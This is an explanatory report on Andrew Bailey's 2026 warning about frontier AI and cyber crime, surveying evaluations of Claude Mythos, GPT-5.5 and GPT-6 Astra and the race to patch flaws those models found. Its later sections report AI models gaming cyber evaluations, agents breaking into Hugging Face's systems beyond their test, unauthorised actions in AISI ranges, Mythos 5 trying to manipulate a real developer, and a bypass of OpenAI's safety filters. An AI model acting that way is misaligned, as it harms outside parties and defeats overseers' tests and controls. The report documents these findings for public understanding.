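# Andrew Bailey's "OMG moment" remark on frontier AI and cyber crime

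## What did Andrew Bailey say, and why did it carry weight?

Andrew Bailey is the governor of the Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank. On Monday 14 September 2026, he spoke at Merchant Taylors' Hall in London at the annual dinner of the City of London Police Authority Board, which oversees the police force of the capital's financial district. He said that hearing about the advances in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) had been "one of those OMG moments", and that "we need to arm ourselves well". Hunt and Koopman (2026) reported the remarks the next day in *Andrew Bailey*, an article for City AM, a London business newspaper.

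No full text of the speech appears to be public, which is slightly unusual. The Bank's website has Bailey's *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026), a lecture he had given ten days earlier, and the government's website has Jarvis's *Working with partners to tackle cyber crime and fraud*, the security minister's speech to the same dinner in 2025. What is known of Bailey's speech at the 2026 dinner comes from press reporting, and in practice from the few sentences that Hunt and Koopman quoted.

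Those sentences do not quite match the headline above them, which called the latest AI advances an "OMG moment" for cyber crime. Bailey placed the moment at the time when he "first heard" of the advances, and said that nothing he had seen, heard or read since had changed his view. The newspaper added the words "for cyber crime". In the quoted passages he named no model, incident or type of offence. The newspaper's reading is still fair, since he was speaking to a police audience and said that the country needed their "dedicated resource and expertise more than ever". He also twice described the pace of progress as exponential, once qualifying it with "seemingly".

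Bailey's remark was probably less of a response to the news than its date suggested. Over the preceding weekend Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had called on AI companies to "slow the pace" of improvements to their most powerful systems. He said that Anthropic would give independent evaluators more access to its safety work, and he urged rival developers to coordinate. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, backed the call. Altman wrote that pacing had become a "primary topic" of discussion inside OpenAI. Hunt and Koopman set Bailey's speech against this background, but nothing they quoted shows him answering Amodei. Amodei wanted developers to advance more slowly, while Bailey, at least that evening, wanted defenders to get stronger.

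### Hacking, fraud and the words for them

The phrase "cyber crime" covers two activities that have little in common technically. One is crime against computers, usually called hacking. Hackers break into a system to steal from it, spy on it or shut it down, or they plant ransomware, which locks the victim's files until the victim pays. The other is crime committed through computers, mostly fraud, such as fake investment advertisements or messages made to look as if they came from the victim's bank.

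Hacking relies on finding weaknesses in machines and fraud on persuading people, so an AI model could become very good at one without getting any better at the other. They also require different defences, because a software update won't protect a customer who decides to send money after a convincing phone call.

The Daily Mail had carried an article by Connor Axiotes that criticised the Bank's own cyber defences. Bailey (2026) replied on 23 July, in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, that this criticism was "totally wrong". He wrote that the public should worry about the wider risk to the financial sector and its customers. Frontier AI might make cyber attacks faster and easier, outages more disruptive, and scams more convincing. A bank can also cause an outage itself, with no criminal involved, by changing its software in a hurry.

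Three terms describe how hacking works. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or method that makes use of it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Once somebody discovers a vulnerability, a race begins between those who would write an exploit and those who must write a patch, and the patch protects nobody until each organisation that runs the software has tested and installed it. A model that finds flaws quickly therefore makes work for defenders even if no criminal ever touches it. Bailey told a House of Lords committee in the spring of 2026 that "we are all facing a large amount of patching at the moment", according to City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI*. (Financial regulators also speak of "vulnerabilities" when they mean weak points in markets, such as heavy borrowing by investment funds. Bailey's letters contain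 the word in both senses.)

Who can obtain a model matters as much as what it can do. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and block customers who make them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour, and can run or alter the model themselves. The developer cannot recall it once it has been downloaded. In a letter of 9 July to Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, Bailey (2026) wrote that, on the expert evidence, it was only a matter of time before strong hacking ability spread, including through open-weight models with far weaker safeguards.

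### When the shock came

Bailey did not say in September when he had first heard the news, but it was probably in April 2026. Speaking at Columbia University in New York on 14 April, he said it would be reasonable to think that the war in the Gulf was the latest challenge to central bankers, until one woke up "last Friday" to find that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reported the remark, along with his view that central banks and regulators had to understand the model's implications quickly.

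The model was Claude Mythos. According to City AM's *Bank of England*, Anthropic had decided not to release it to the public for fear that hostile actors would use it for hacking, and had instead shared it with some governments and with technology companies such as Apple and Microsoft. At Columbia, Bailey sounded as if he was still finding out what the model could do. He said the issue was how far it would be able to identify vulnerabilities in other systems that attackers could then exploit. He also said the cyber threat "never goes away" and that public servants could only keep mitigating it. He described the model as the newer of two challenges. City AM took him to be suggesting that Mythos threatened the world economy as much as the Iran war did, but he did not compare the size of the two threats in the remarks it quoted.

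The "OMG moment" and the Friday before Columbia appear to be the same moment, but this is an inference. In both remarks Bailey recalled being surprised by a piece of news, and in his July letter he dated the Bank's focus on frontier AI and cyber risk to the release of Mythos. He could have had an earlier private briefing in mind. The subject was not new to the Bank in April. Bailey's July letter refers to a letter of 1 April, before the Mythos news, in which the Bank had told the committee that it was working AI scenarios into its cyber tests of the financial system. He seems to have been surprised by how far the models had come.

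In the months that followed, he treated the matter as urgent. At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, the international body he chairs, on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's cyber defences, according to the law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). He told the Lords committee that AI was in an "exponential" phase, a word he would use again at the police dinner.

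By July Bailey had more evidence, and his position had become both firmer and more qualified. He told Hillier that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown a similar jump in ability. But he also cautioned that success on a simulated network does not prove that a model can reliably attack a well-defended real one. He said the best models still struggled to work persistently and covertly in more demanding conditions. They could also be expensive to run at scale, their developers limited access to the strongest versions, and people seemed so far to have used them mostly for good, to find and fix flaws. He did not expect these limits to last, and he warned that further progress could quickly reduce some of them.

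The quoted parts of the September speech include none of those qualifications. Bailey may have made them and reporters left them out, or an after-dinner speech may not have been the place for them. Either way, the July letter is the better guide to what he thinks, and the "OMG" line is a short, vivid version of it without the qualifications.

### From bond markets to cyber risk

Bailey's letters to the G20, the group of large economies, show the same change at a more formal level. He writes them as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), addressing the group's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meetings. They set out what he considers most likely to go wrong in the world's financial system, and ministers' officials read them closely for changes of emphasis. Judging by the summary from the Financial Stability Board (2025), the main points of his first letter, in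 July 2025, were international coordination, his plans for the FSB (including better surveillance of risks) and its work on climate.

The letter of 13 April 2026, which the Financial Stability Board (2026) published, was mostly about the economic shock from the conflict in the Middle East. Bailey feared a "double or triple whammy", in which several weak points in the system would give way together. The summary from the Financial Stability Board (2026) picked out three that needed closer watching:

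- **Government bonds.** A small number of funds had borrowed heavily to pursue similar strategies in several countries. If they all had to sell at once, trading in the most important bond markets could seize up.
- **Asset prices.** Shares and other risky assets remained expensive by historical standards in spite of the war.
- **Private credit.** This is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Investors had been asking for their money back, and the loans are opaque enough that trouble at a few borrowers could frighten everyone.

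In this letter, Bailey mentioned AI only when discussing asset prices. Companies in the sector needed enormous investment and had uncertain returns, so their valuations could fall sharply. He did not mention cyber risk.

By late August AI had a second, more prominent place in Bailey's warnings. In a letter dated 28 August, ahead of a G20 meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, Bailey (2026) repeated his concerns about sovereign debt, private credit and stretched valuations, then turned to the growing autonomy and "threat capabilities" of frontier models. He wrote that these models might materially alter the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk, nearly the same phrase he had used to Hillier seven weeks earlier. Attackers might need less time, reach more targets at once and spend less on each. The damage could spread because so many financial firms depend on the same few technology suppliers.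 *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026) quoted him at length on this point. Bailey added that "AI will not respect national borders", so a country with weak defences could cause trouble for others.

Bailey's widely reported remark about the "most immediate concern" is more ambiguous than the coverage suggested. Seers, reporting for Reuters, had Bailey saying without qualification that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate concern for the global financial system. The wording in Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* is "For the financial system, the most immediate concern is", followed by the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk. In the press release from the Financial Stability Board (2026), the equivalent sentence comes straight after one about the various abilities of frontier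 models. So Bailey may have meant that, of all the worries frontier AI raises, cyber risk is the most immediate for finance, which is a weaker claim than saying that it now outranks a collapse in the bond market. The FSB's own staff seem to have preferred the stronger reading, since the line on its website under Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) calls it the most immediate concern to the financial system without further context.

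On either reading the change from April is large, though the dates make it look a little larger than it was. Bailey learned of Mythos on a Friday, the April letter went out the following Monday, and he spoke at Columbia the day after that. He had very likely settled most of the letter before he heard about Mythos, with the war in mind. The letter doesn't mention cyber risk, but this is weak evidence that he was unworried, given what he said in New York the next day. The letters do show that an alarm he first voiced in conversation became a formal warning to governments in about four and a half months. The warning again appeared alongside other risks in his letter of 12 October, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) picked out volatile sovereign bonds, private credit and AI from that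 letter.

### What Bailey's two posts let him do

Bailey's remark carried weight because of his two jobs and what people in those jobs get to see. He is not a computer scientist, and he presented no new evidence at the dinner.

The Bank of England, which Bailey leads as governor, sets interest rates. It also supervises banks and insurers, through its Prudential Regulation Authority, and the payment and clearing systems that markets depend on. It can require these firms to show that they could withstand an attack. In his letter to the Daily Mail, Bailey mentioned stress tests and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. He told Hillier that part of what the Bank knows about individual firms' defences is confidential and that he could give her only an overall assessment. The Bank also talks regularly to AI developers and to two government bodies, the National Cyber Security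 Centre and the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Some of the evidence behind his warning is therefore better than anything in the newspapers, but the public cannot check it.

As chair of the FSB, Bailey has a wider audience than he does at the Bank, but less power. The board brings together the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international institutions and standard-setters. It coordinates their work and promotes common policies, but it cannot pass laws or fine anyone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* describes it as an advisory body. When he urged the G20 in August to make safe model release a priority "on a global basis", he was asking governments to do something that neither the FSB nor the Bank could do.

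The Bank does not license AI models or decide when a company may release one, and it has no power to investigate fraudsters or take down fraudulent advertisements. It shares responsibility for the financial sector's cyber defences with the Treasury, which is the lead government department for the sector's resilience, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat their customers. Banks also rely on electricity and telecoms, which other authorities oversee. Bailey told Hillier that if AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack, financial stability depends more directly on those industries' defences.

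This partly explains why a central banker was addressing a police dinner. Open Council Network's *City of London Police Authority Board* describes how the board holds the City force's commissioner to account and sets the force's priorities. City of London Corporation's *City of London responds to police reform White Paper* (2026) refers to the force's national role in fighting fraud. At the 2025 dinner, the board's chair, Tijs Broeke, told police, business and political leaders that Britain must treat fraud and cyber crime as urgently as street crime, according to City of London Corporation's *City policing chair* (2025). The invitation also had a political background. The City's local authority had been worried that police reform would take the national role away from its force. According to Open Council Network's summary of council papers, the authority's policy chairman met Bailey on 23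 June, apparently in 2025, and the authority wrote to Bailey about that threat. His hosts therefore had their own reason to welcome his praise for specialist expertise in September.

The occasion also made it less clear what he was warning about. If the inference about April is right, he was shocked by news about hacking, specifically a model that could find and use flaws in software. The people in the room deal largely with fraud, where the victim is usually a person and the software may be working properly. Bailey has since pursued both subjects. At the end of September, he asked governments to do more testing of frontier models before their release (Lyon, 2026, *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*). Two weeks later, he called on social media companies to take more responsibility for online fraud (Koopman, 2026, *Bailey demands crackdown on 'downright criminal'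 social media fraud*).

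## Which AI advances was he reacting to, and what can models do now?

The news that first alarmed Bailey was almost certainly the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April 2026, three days before the Friday he recalled at Columbia. OpenAI released a rival, GPT-5.5, later that month. On 3 September, eleven days before Bailey spoke at the police dinner, it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach "Critical", the top level of cyber capability on the company's own scale.

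### Two models in April

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not train specifically for hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. They argue that the same improvements that make a model better at repairing software also make it better at attacking software. They work for Anthropic, so this is the company's account of its own product. They report that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits for them, when a user told it to. According to them, the user didn't have to be an expert. Anthropic engineers with no security training set it a task in the evening and found a complete, working exploit the next morning.

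Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the same task of turning a set of already patched flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Carlini and colleagues also ran their models against roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failures the models could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 got past the second level once, and Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

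This jump in writing exploits, more than in finding flaws, led Anthropic to hold the model back. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called it one of the company's main reasons for avoiding a general release. They were most concerned that the model could combine partial exploits into a complete attack. Anthropic hoped to give defenders a head start before other developers had models as strong.

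Anthropic therefore offered the model to selected organisations under a scheme described in *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. It later extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations.

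OpenAI, by contrast, made GPT-5.5 broadly available, with filters meant to block dangerous requests, and reserved the most sensitive functions for security professionals who had verified their identity. It rated the model "High" for cyber capability but not "Critical". A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

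OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 the lower rating because of its results in a test on widely used, well-protected software. The model could keep searching for flaws for several days and found credible leads, but it never produced a complete working attack. It was weak at judging which leads deserved more effort.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours of expert work to find a method that bypassed the filters on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then strengthened the filters, but AISI could not verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI sent back had a configuration fault.

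### From short puzzles to whole networks

Most of what outsiders know about these models' cyber skill comes from AISI, which has tested it since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder. Its basic test is the capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise borrowed from hacking competitions. The model must exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". AISI sorts the challenges into four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at the top level, expert. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. GPT-5.5 scored about 67%, with a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the two were indistinguishable on this measure.

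A success rate depends on how hard the tester chose to make the puzzles, which makes it a poor guide to progress over time. AISI therefore also calculates a time horizon. It attaches to each task the time that a human expert would need, then uses a model's results across all the tasks to estimate the length of task at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the answer was 16 minutes. This does not mean that the model worked for 16 minutes. It means that on tasks like AISI's that take an expert 16 minutes, the model would be expected to succeed four times in five. (Some researchers use a 50% success rate, which gives longer and more impressive horizons for the same model.)

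In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the revised rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year rather than nearly threefold. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. It did not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend still.

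These figures are approximate. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, so the suite had become too easy to measure either model's limit.

AISI also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word), which held the scores down. It set the limit because without one the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

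The trend looks more reliable than any single point on it. When AISI left out one model at a time, the pre-Mythos doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR, a research non-profit that measures how long AI systems can work on their own, uses different tasks from general software engineering, and its results imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested offensive cyber skills with the help of ten security professionals and arrived at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The three groups used partly different tasks and all found a doubling time of four to six months. However, they all measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so any fault in that method would affect all three estimates. Human time is only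 a rough proxy, because a model can fail at something people do quickly and easily do something they find hard.

Unlike someone solving a puzzle, a real intruder has to explore a network, move from machine to machine and recover from mistakes, over hours or weeks. To test models in more realistic conditions, AISI built two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to fully controlling it, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. AISI gave each model ten attempts at a range, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and counted how many it completed.

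| Model, and when the result appeared in 2026 | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested (April) | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 (April, at launch) | 1 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models finely, and luck could explain the gap between one success and three, or even between three and six. Average progress on "The Last Ones" is a more reliable measure. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. The completed runs still matter because no model had finished either range before. "Cooling Tower" is weaker evidence about attacks on factories or power stations than its name suggests. When Mythos Preview failed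 there in April, it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the simulation, before its skill with industrial equipment was tested.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, relied heavily on these results. It said that recent frontier models had completed both ranges, although only the newer version of Mythos Preview had done so. It also highlighted one challenge in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its original code. GPT-5.5 finished the challenge in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, roughly 70 times faster than a human expert, who would need about 12 hours. This ratio comes from one task at which the model did well, so it would be a mistake to apply it to hacking in general. But time horizons measure how long a task takes a human, and this example shows that a model can finish a "12-hour" task much sooner.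 An organisation that plans its defences around the pace of a human intruder could have far less time than it expects.

### What the spring tests left out

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The ranges it completed were small, weakly protected simulated networks, and the model started with access to them. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, which might have ended the attack early in a real company.

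The Bank found a second limit in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. METR had asked whether the AI agents that leading companies use internally could start running somewhere without permission, for example by installing copies of themselves. It judged that they plausibly had the means to do so but could not do it robustly. METR was not testing attacks on banks or anyone else, but the Bank took the finding to suggest that the best models still struggled to work persistently and covertly. The same caveat in Bailey's July letter therefore seems to rest on a study of a somewhat different question. The inference is indirect but reasonable, because an agent that cannot keep itself running unnoticed would probably struggle to keep an intrusion going unnoticed.

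The tests' token limit, however, lowered the results. Mythos Preview was still improving on the ranges when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected that it would have got further with more, which an attacker with money could buy.

### Were the claims inflated?

Anthropic had announced that its model was too dangerous to sell to the public, and many people suspected that the announcement also served as marketing. In May, the consultancy Airbus Protect (2026) published an article by Rhidian Jowers that urged readers to look past the marketing. After AISI's first test, Quinn, writing for the technology news site Digit, considered the "much-hyped" model still unproven, because AISI could not say whether it would make any progress against a well-defended system. Others observed that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests, and that OpenAI had released it broadly without a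 catastrophe.

In April, more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so the company could not responsibly describe them. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. They published digital fingerprints of the withheld findings, which will let outsiders confirm later that the company had them at the time, but these gave sceptics little to examine in April.

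The best attempt to settle the matter is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In June, it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well models write exploits, and Epoch AI had no doubt that Mythos Preview was a large advance at this. The index is not wholly independent of the developers, because it includes results that they reported themselves, and one of the four tests that contributed most to the jump was Anthropic's own.

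Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen no gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview had two versions, an early one and a much stronger one that went to Anthropic's partners in April. Several published comparisons had used the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. If Epoch AI is right, this also explains the two sets of AISI results, because AISI's cautious first post described a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners were using.

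The sceptics have a stronger case on finding flaws. The companies with access to Mythos Preview reported far more flaws than usual that spring, but they had also been given a lot of free computing to look for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same effort. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this is suggestive at most. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found more advanced kinds of problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI accepted most of this, but thought the model had a practical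 advantage in this area because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

Bailey's description of GPT-5.5 as a second "step change" is more open to dispute. AISI's results support it. But experts from AISI's counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model before release and, according to OpenAI, saw only a marginal increase over the company's earlier GPT-5.3-Codex.

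Test scores in general may also be too high. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, with models sometimes taking shortcuts around the set task. A model may also have read about an old flaw during training. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs web pages' code, but OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated. In one case Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second set from flaws disclosed after the end of Astra's training data, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor. It also discovered two flaws that nobody had known about, which it therefore could not have memorised, and used them in its attacks.

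So the accusation of hype is wrong about writing exploits, which was Anthropic's main stated worry, but has some merit when it comes to finding flaws. Benchmarks alone can't show whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model, because that also depends on who would have used it and how quickly everyone else could patch their systems.

### What had changed by December

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. It was modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but US export controls interrupted its availability for a while. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 came later in the year. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists further cybersecurity gains for 5.1, which the company again limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

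One benchmark allows a rough comparison across both companies. The security firm Irregular runs CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to carry a long, multi-stage attack through to the end. In the course of 2026 the average success rate went from 9% for GPT-5.4 to 26% for GPT-5.5, 29% for Mythos Preview, 37% for Mythos 5 and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. (The number of scenarios fell from 11 to 10 along the way, so the last figure may not be strictly comparable.)

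OpenAI was unusually public about Astra before its release. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unfinished model was Critical, and that it was pausing internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. The public version refuses much of the cyber work that the tests measured. OpenAI at first limited the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders.

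The main evidence for the rating is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that came with the release. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard tools, up to 64 assistant agents and the goal of breaking in. The experts could stop Astra for safety reasons but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts then realised that their test copy lacked some of the public release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

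Producing a complete attack on well-protected software is the clearest example of a limit that models have overcome. GPT-5.5 could not do it in April, but Astra could less than five months later. Models may have passed this limit earlier than OpenAI's tests suggest, because Anthropic's researchers reported in April that Mythos Preview had written an exploit that broke out of a browser's protective layers.

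How far it has fallen is less certain, because an outside evaluation gave different results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the tests, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real, current software and devices. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra's discoveries included serious, previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and a mobile phone. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. Astra did break into a browser, but the test configuration had one important protection switched off.

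The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because the targets were different and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Irregular's difficulty grades are also only predictions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the "hard" challenges than on the "easy" ones. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems, but the company has published details of success against two. It has seen more evidence than it can safely release and may well be right. The public evidence suggests that the best models can sometimes defeat well-protected software, given source code and a day or two, but the claim that they can do so routinely still rests on OpenAI's judgement.

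Models have made less visible progress at avoiding detection. Astra succeeded on 52% of attempts at Irregular's evasion challenges, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 54% for GPT-5.5 in April. Over the same months, scores on Irregular's challenges for finding and exploiting flaws rose to 100%. One OpenAI test suggests some progress at evasion. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to get through a simulated network that temporarily locks a model out if it trips too many defences at once, though a pass required only one success in 16 tries.

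Nobody seems to have published a test of a frontier model against a network defended by a competent human team. AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and incident response, but the ranges it used in July to compare open-weight models still had no active defenders. Bailey's caveat about well-defended targets therefore still stands largely because nobody has tested it publicly, which is little reason for comfort.

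METR's finding about unauthorised operation has held up less well. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. AISI then ran seven models through 122 attempts on two cyber ranges between 25 and 28 July, and found 19 unauthorised actions across ten of those attempts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In one case, Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer. AISI described the agents' behaviour as sustained and directed at real people and organisations.

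METR had in mind an agent that establishes itself somewhere and keeps going, which neither incident quite matches. But the incidents make it harder than it was in May to argue that agents lack the persistence to do harm outside the place where they are supposed to work.

It is also unclear how inclined the newest model is to act this way. OpenAI built tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in and found that Astra never went after the forbidden systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to in 56% of runs. In September AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The tests put the model in different situations, and evidently good behaviour in one does not guarantee good behaviour in the other.

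All of these are closed models, and the best open-weight models were weaker when AISI last published results on them. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. In a separate comparison, AISI found that two others, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them.

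## Do these models help attackers more than defenders?

So far the models seem to have helped defenders more. Defenders got the strongest ones first and have used them to find thousands of flaws in their own software. But each machine running the software stays vulnerable until someone checks the flaw, reports it, writes a patch and installs it there. AI has sped up those steps much less than it has sped up finding flaws, and attackers can skip most of them.

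### The life of a vulnerability

AI has made the most difference in finding software flaws. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The Bank of England's July report singled out Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Palo Alto Networks disclosed 75 issues in its May update, most of which frontier models had found. It grouped them into 26 public entries, more than five times its usual monthly total of fewer than five.

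The rise also shows up across the industry. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large software organisations disclosed, and June's total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement. Part of the increase may come from people looking harder. Attackers can also search for flaws, and they can read the same open-source code as defenders.

The next step is to check whether the flaws a model reports are real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has looked at it. Anthropic sends many of its candidates to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one and judge how serious it is. By 2 November, the firms had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 candidates they had reviewed.

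Reports from other sources can be much worse. PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, relies on a small security team of volunteers and contractors. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a team member reads every report and tries to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (The PHP Foundation, 2026) reports that the team published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and 21 October and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. An attacker can test an exploit more simply by running it, and usually loses little if it fails.

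Whoever finds the flaw then reports it privately to the software's maintainers. By convention, the details stay secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The secrecy protects users only until an attacker finds the same flaw, which is more likely when many people are running similar models over the same code. VulnCheck, a security company, reviewed Anthropic's public findings and identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This suggests that other researchers can find the same flaws, and that criminals can too.

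Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Models can draft the fix, which seems to help most when an organisation owns the code. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, with a model already on general sale. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

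Publishing the patch starts the last and most awkward stage. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what the flaw was and attack anyone who hasn't updated. AI makes that quicker. An organisation that uses the software has to find out which of its systems run it, decide how much each one matters, test the patch and install it without breaking anything. The Bank expects old technology, complicated approval procedures and large numbers of outside suppliers to slow this down even when everyone knows about the flaw.

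### How many of the flaws have maintainers patched?

Anthropic publishes running totals for the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many of these flaws maintainers had patched by 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures as of 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
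| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 (7%) | 5,087 (13%) |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

Both percentages are shares of the candidates. Reporting and patching have each sped up, but the number of flaws that maintainers know about but have not visibly patched has roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Over those five and a half months, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 650 a month, while the total of patched flaws grew by about 100 a month.

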